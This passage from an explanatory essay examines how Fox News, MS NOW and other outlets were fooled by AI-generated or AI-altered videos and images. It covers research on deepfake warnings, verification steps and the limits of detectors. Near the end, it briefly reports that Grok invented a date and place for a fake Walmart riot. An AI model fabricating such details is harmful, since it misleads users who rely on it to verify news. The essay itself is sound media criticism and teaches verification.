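Techdirt objected that this misdescribes the mistake, which was more than a missing label. Fox had reported the videos as news because it took them for genuine complaints and threats, and without them there was no story. Techdirt argued that by rewriting the article at the same address and under the same date, Fox gave the impression that it had been covering viral AI videos all along. In *Fox News Got Duped by AI*, a video for the political site The Bulwark, Tim Miller went further and accused Fox of lying about what had happened. *‘Gobsmacking’: Media Industry Observers Call Out Fox News’s Website*, by DePaolo, reports other reactions, including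 that of Brian Stelter, CNN's media analyst, who found both the error and the note "gobsmacking". Kaczynski wrote that he was not sure he had seen anything like the rewrite before.

Many of these critics work for Fox's competitors or have long opposed the channel. Some of their claims, such as Techdirt's theory that Fox's business model makes it publish this kind of story, can't be proved by comparing the two versions. But their description of the changes is easy to check against the screenshots, and they are right about the wording of the note.

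Fox did some things properly. It changed the article within about a day, put "AI videos" at the start of the new headline, and admitted in writing that the earlier version had been wrong about something. Keeping the same web address also had an advantage, because anyone who followed an old link from social media would reach the corrected text.

The Society of Professional Journalists asks journalists in its code of ethics to correct mistakes promptly and prominently, and to explain their corrections clearly. Fox was reasonably prompt, but it put the note at the bottom of the page, which many readers never reach. The note was also unclear. Readers who saw only the rewritten article could not learn from the note that Fox had reported a threat to ransack stores, or that it no longer stood by that report. Fox also did not specify which videos it meant by "some videos", or whether any genuine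 evidence remained.

An adequate note would have been only slightly longer. Fox needed to state that an earlier version, under a different headline, had reported threats by SNAP recipients, that the videos behind this claim appeared to be fake or were unverified, and that it was withdrawing the claim. Instead of publishing such a retraction, Fox corrected a detail, later removed the page, and gave no explanation when the Times asked for one. Removing the page stopped new readers from finding the story there, but it also took down the only admission of error that Fox is known to have published.

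Parker Molloy, a media critic whom Techdirt quotes, thought the discussion of AI missed a more basic fault. Molloy argued that the article would have been bad journalism even if every woman in the clips had been real, because it presented a few outrageous posts as typical of everyone on food stamps. Critics call this "nut-picking". Miller, whom Wilkins quotes, made much the same point, accusing Fox of choosing "a handful of people" who would appeal to its audience's racial prejudice.

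This seems right, and it also applies to the New York Post's story. Even if all the people the Post quoted were real recipients and meant what they said, they would be a handful out of about 42 million, and a reporter found them by looking for angry videos. A count of such videos can't show how many recipients intended to steal, or even whether the threats were unusual for TikTok. Checking the clips for signs of AI would have spared Fox the embarrassment, but it would not have made the headline a fair description of SNAP recipients.

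### Whether a warning undoes a fake video

Even a clear and prominent note might not have fully undone the effect of the clips. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, on what happens when people watch a video after learning that it is fake.

In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video in which John Carter, an invented local official, seemed to have been secretly filmed admitting to a bribe. The researchers made the video by swapping one actor's face for another's. Some participants first read a warning that this particular video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely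 not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

In the second experiment, the average rating was 2.14 among people who saw the fake without a warning, 0.62 among those who had read the specific warning, and −0.29 in the control group. The warning therefore removed much of the video's influence, but not all of it. The participants' written explanations showed a similar pattern. Without a warning, 86.5 percent judged Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason, compared with 47.1 percent with the warning and 10.4 percent in the control group. Each of these groups had fewer than 50 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

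The third experiment is closer to the food-stamp clips. British participants watched an AI-generated video in which a young vegan influencer called Amelia Palmer confessed to her followers that someone had seen her eating meat. Because of the warning, the share who relied on the video to believe the confession fell from 87.5 to 56 percent. Thirty of the warned participants said they believed the video was a deepfake, but half of them still relied on it.

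Carter and Palmer were invented, so participants may have answered as if the video were part of a story, the way a filmgoer might call a character guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. In a larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people in Britain read an account of a hit-and-run accident, and some then watched an AI-generated witness blame a local politician. Viewers who had read a warning thought the politician less likely to be guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more likely than people who had seen no video. This strengthens the main finding, but the politician was invented too, so the same objection applies.

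The warnings in the experiments all came immediately before the video. Fox's note came at the end of an article, and anyone who read the original on Friday and never went back did not see it. The note probably had less effect than those warnings, but nobody has measured it. Participants in the experiments also judged the guilt of one person, while the Fox clips encouraged readers to judge millions of people, many of whom they may already have distrusted.

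Clark and Lewandowsky also tested false warnings. They told some participants that the genuine video of Carter's confession, in which an actor played Carter without any face swap, was a deepfake. Many believed the warning. Of those warned, 65.8 percent judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 89.7 percent of those who saw it without a warning. The researchers therefore advise being certain that a video is fake before labelling it fake. If HuffPost is right about the "taxpayer's responsibility" clip, Fox wrongly labelled a video of a real woman as fake.

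## Other newsrooms that were fooled, and the checks that catch such videos

Rob Schmitt, an anchor on Newsmax, a smaller conservative rival of Fox, repeated the welfare queen stereotype shortly before benefits lapsed. Mediaite's *NewsMax Anchor Claims Americans Using SNAP Benefits to ‘Get Their Weaves’ Done* reported his claim that food-stamp recipients use their benefits to "get their weaves" done. He was interviewing Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, about the shutdown. Recipients could use benefits that way only by first selling them illegally. Some people do, but Schmitt was talking about recipients in general.

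Newsmax also covered Fox's embarrassment, in a report that the radio station WJBC (2025) carried on 2 November. The report quoted several of Fox's critics, including the Tennessee Holler, which wrote that Fox had changed its story "when called out".

### The altered portrait of Alex Pretti

On 26 January 2026 MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, whose audience is largely liberal, mistakenly showed a partly AI-generated portrait of Alex Pretti. Border Patrol agents had shot dead Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive-care nurse, in Minneapolis two days earlier. The portrait was on screen as the host Nicolle Wallace told viewers that the Trump administration was demanding "that you not believe your eyes and ears".

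The AI-enhanced photo of Alex Pretti began as his official portrait from the Department of Veterans Affairs. The available copy was poor because it was a photo of a photo, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026). Somebody, probably an internet user, ran it through a generative model to get a clearer one. Such a model can't recover detail that the camera never caught. It uses the old picture and a written request to draw a new, similar picture, usually with a better-looking person in it. In the new picture, Pretti had broader shoulders, more tanned skin and a less pronounced nose. The embroidered lettering on his scrubs had turned into gibberish, which a picture editor could have spotted by zooming in.

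Fox News reported that viewers caught the error soon after the broadcast because the portrait didn't match one that Pretti's union had supplied. The commentator Megyn Kelly suggested that MS NOW had not thought "their hero was hot enough", though she acknowledged that someone else might have made the edit. *MS NOW Forced to Take Down ‘AI-Enhanced’ Image of Alex Pretti* (2026), on Kelly's website, shows that the channel had begun correcting the mistake by 27 January.

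MS NOW's parent company, Versant, said the channel had found the image online and did not know it had been altered, according to Media Bias Fact Check's *Did MS NOW Share an AI-Manipulated Photo of Alex Pretti?* (2026). That is believable, since the Daily Mail and International Business Times ran the same image.

MS NOW re-edited the segment on YouTube and added a note saying it had "swapped out the original thumbnail image" because it was "an AI-enhanced image of Alex Pretti". This was more specific than Fox's food-stamp note, since it identified the picture. But it mentioned only the thumbnail, not that the portrait had also been on television or how it differed from the real one. The error did less damage than Fox's because, although the portrait altered Pretti's face, he was a real person and federal agents had killed him, whereas Fox had no story without its clips.

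A worse picture from Minneapolis reached the US Senate. Somebody had used AI to sharpen a dark, blurry frame from a video of the encounter between Pretti and the agents. Lead Stories (2026) laid the result over the original frame and found that the AI had removed a kneeling agent's head and hands and drawn another agent's hand, with a wedding band, in place of the head. According to the aggregator Particle News, Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, displayed an altered image in a floor speech on 30 January, and his office later expressed regret and said staff had not realised that it was edited. Particle News conflates this image with MS NOW's portrait, but the headless agent it describes belongs to the shooting scene.

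Fox made another video mistake in March 2026, this time without AI. It showed old footage of a hatless President Trump in its coverage of a dignified transfer, the ceremony in which the military receives the bodies of dead service members. OPB's *Fox News apologizes for showing old video of a hatless Donald Trump* (2026) reports that the anchor Griff Jenkins corrected the error on air that Sunday, and that the company said, "We regret the error and apologize for the incorrect footage". Critics were not satisfied, but Fox had described the mistake accurately and apologised for it on the channel where it happened, neither of which it did for the food-stamp article.

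### Why newsrooms believe fakes

Techdirt argues that a newsroom that looks for stories confirming its audience's biases about marginalised groups is ideally set up to amplify rage bait. On this view, Fox failed to check the clips because they suited its viewers, and better software would not have helped much.

Hany Farid, who studies digital forgeries at the University of California, Berkeley, put more weight on wishful thinking when WBUR's *Can we even trust videos anymore?* raised the Fox case. If a clip fits a narrative that people want, Farid said, "you don't even have to have the videos be that good". Business Insider made a similar argument from a fake clip shared by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. The clip showed a confrontation with officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a popular genre of fake video. Fortune (2026) described many such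 fakes, in which people yell at the officers or throw food in their faces. LeCun did not recognize the fake, even though he knows far more than most journalists about how these generators work.

Chris Cuomo, an anchor at the cable channel NewsNation, had even less excuse. In August 2025 he shared a deepfake in which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez appeared to call a jeans advertisement "blatant Nazi propaganda". Press coverage collected in the OECD's *Chris Cuomo Shares AI-Generated Deepfake of AOC, Spreading Misinformation* (2025) noted that the video was marked as parody. Ocasio-Cortez pointed out the error and told Cuomo, "Please use your critical thinking skills," in a post quoted by Political Wire (2025).

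The host of an hour-long WBUR programme about not believing things too easily repeated two common errors about the Fox article by saying that the fake interview about selling benefits "actually made it onto Fox News".

If outlets mainly fail to check material that suits their audiences, their errors should match their audiences' politics. Fox's fake videos of welfare mothers and MS NOW's flattering portrait of a victim whom the Trump administration's critics were mourning both fit this pattern. The Daily Mail doesn't, because it is a conservative paper and ran the same portrait. Most likely, it needed a sharp picture of someone in the news and used one that was already circulating.

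These cases can't show which kind of outlet errs more often, because Fox's opponents search its coverage for mistakes, and Kelly and other critics of MS NOW do the same with that network. An error that favors an outlet's own side is therefore more likely to become famous than one that favors the other side. A fair comparison would need a random sample of the user-made videos that each outlet published, checked by someone who didn't know which outlet had used them.

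Farid's explanation and Techdirt's are also compatible. Anyone may briefly believe a clip that suits their views, but a news organisation can have a second person check it before publication. Techdirt in effect accuses Fox of having little reason to do so. The published evidence doesn't settle whether that is true, because Fox has never said who read the food-stamp article before it went up.

### From the first upload to a second source

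Most of the checks that expose a fake need no special software. Fact-checkers usually look into a clip's origin before they examine the footage itself. Snopes (2026), describing its work on the Pretti pictures, recommends first asking who posted the image and in what context, where and when it was taken, and where it first appeared. The first upload matters because people who copy a clip often drop the caption and the label.

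Earlier copies of a video can help expose it as fake. In November 2026, Lead Stories checked a 14-second video of snakes falling from the sky, which an account on X had posted with the comment that Palestinians were now claiming Israel was dropping snakes on Gaza (*FAKE Video Shows Snakes Raining From Sky*, 2026). Lead Stories found other versions online, one of them from April. Some seemed to show the same dusty corral and water buffalo, but with a different woman running through and filming herself, which is hard to explain if somebody really filmed the scene.

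The next step is to check the account that posted the video. One of the snake videos was on an Instagram profile that carried the platform's AI label, and its owner advertised as an "ai video creator". These two steps were enough for the Atlanta clip about selling food stamps, because the first uploader had labelled it as AI-generated. An account's older posts can also show that a real person is acting, as they did with the TikTok performer who ranted about benefits.

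If the account doesn't settle the matter, a reporter can contact whoever appears in the video. In October 2026 a fake report imitating the Maine television station WABI claimed that Troy Jackson, the state's Democratic nominee for the US Senate, had threatened to cut staff in half with an axe. The station's general manager replied that the video "was not produced, aired, or authorized by WABI", according to Lead Stories' *FAKE WABI-TV 5 Video Falsely Claims Troy Jackson Threatened To Cut Staff* (2026). A call to Fox 5 Atlanta could have exposed the food-stamp interview in the same way, and Duke's check with a veteran of that newsroom was nearly as good.

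An anonymous woman on TikTok is harder to reach. A reporter can ask for the original file, a conversation and some proof that she receives SNAP, and if she doesn't answer, the reporter has no grounds for calling her a recipient. A video call is weaker proof than it used to be. Farid switched to the face of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, during a Zoom call with a WBUR producer.

A second source should be independent of the first, so a repost doesn't count. Several people filmed Pretti's death, so Reuters could compare a viral still of the shooting with their videos and report that it didn't match, as PetaPixel noted. A crowd stripping a Walmart would also leave other footage, witnesses and calls to the police. An official account is not always a safe substitute for an independent source. The White House published a photograph of the arrest of a protester, Nekima Levy Armstrong, that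 somebody had altered to add tears streaming down her face.

### Could anyone receive $2,500 a month?

A reporter can also check a clip's claims against known facts, and sometimes the date alone is enough to show that a clip is fake. In August 2026, WNYC's *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* described fake videos of the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel commenting on current events while his show was on its summer break.

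For the Atlanta woman's claim of more than $2,500 a month, the test is arithmetic. A household with no income receives the maximum benefit for its size, and for seven people that was $1,571 in October 2025, according to the USDA table that Miller cites in a Lead Stories fact check. She would need another $929. The seven-person maximum works out at about $224 a head:

$$\frac{2{,}500 - 1{,}571}{1{,}571/7} \approx \frac{929}{224} \approx 4.1$$

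Four more people would leave her slightly short, so the household needs five more, or twelve in all. This is an estimate, because the USDA sets the increase for each extra person separately. The answer stays at twelve for any increase between about $186 and $232.

The rest of her story is odd too. She sells $2,000 of her benefits, leaving $500 to feed twelve people, or about $1.40 each a day, unless she spends some of the cash on groceries. A reporter who did this calculation would have asked how many people she lived with.

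The sum shows that the claim needed evidence before anyone repeated it, whoever was speaking. It doesn't prove that the video is fake, because households of twelve exist and real people exaggerate, as the TikTok performer did. A generated character could just as easily quote a correct figure.

### Detectors

Looking closely at the picture still catches some fakes, as Schenk showed with the supposed Walmart riot, but this check is becoming less effective. Farid's experiments suggest that people can no longer reliably tell generated still images and voices from real ones, and in the WBUR interview, recorded in late 2025, he expected video to reach the same point within about a year. Provenance metadata can identify a generator if the metadata has survived copying. The remaining option is an AI detector, which many people would try first.

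Detectors belong near the end of the checks because their results can change as a video plays. This happened with both detectors that Lead Stories ran on the snake video.

| Detector | Lowest reading | Highest reading | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightengine | 1% | 99% | No average given |
| Hive | 0.1%, at 3 seconds | 98.2%, at the end | 70.4% for the video; 98.2% for the speech |

These percentages are the tools' estimates of the likelihood that the material is AI-generated. Somebody who tested a single frame could have come away confident that the video was real or that it was fake, depending on the frame. Hive's average of 70.4 percent isn't much help either, because it combines moments rated almost certainly real with others rated almost certainly fake. Such a swing might mean that the maker mixed real and generated footage, or only that the tool was unreliable on some of the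 frames. The other versions of the scene, with a different woman in the same corral, are better evidence than either score.

Detectors often give a clear answer, and it is often right. Hive rated the audio of the false WABI report 99.1 percent likely to be AI-generated, which agreed with the station's denial. But even a good tool will raise many false alarms if most of the clips it checks are genuine. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tool catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real videos, and that a newsroom gives it 1,000 clips, of which 100 are fake. It will flag 95 fakes and 45 real videos, so about a third of its alarms will be wrong. This is a good reason to find out where a clip came from before interpreting its score.

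General-purpose chatbots are a poor substitute for a detector. When NewsGuard tested three leading chatbots on Sora videos, they failed to recognise the videos as AI-generated in 78 to 95 percent of prompts. Grok failed in the same way, but more severely, when it invented a date and place for the Walmart riot.

Even a reliable score isn't much use with a picture like the Pretti portrait, which shows a real man with an AI-altered jawline. An editor could infer from a high score that AI had been used somewhere in the picture, but would still have to compare it with the official portrait to find out what had changed.
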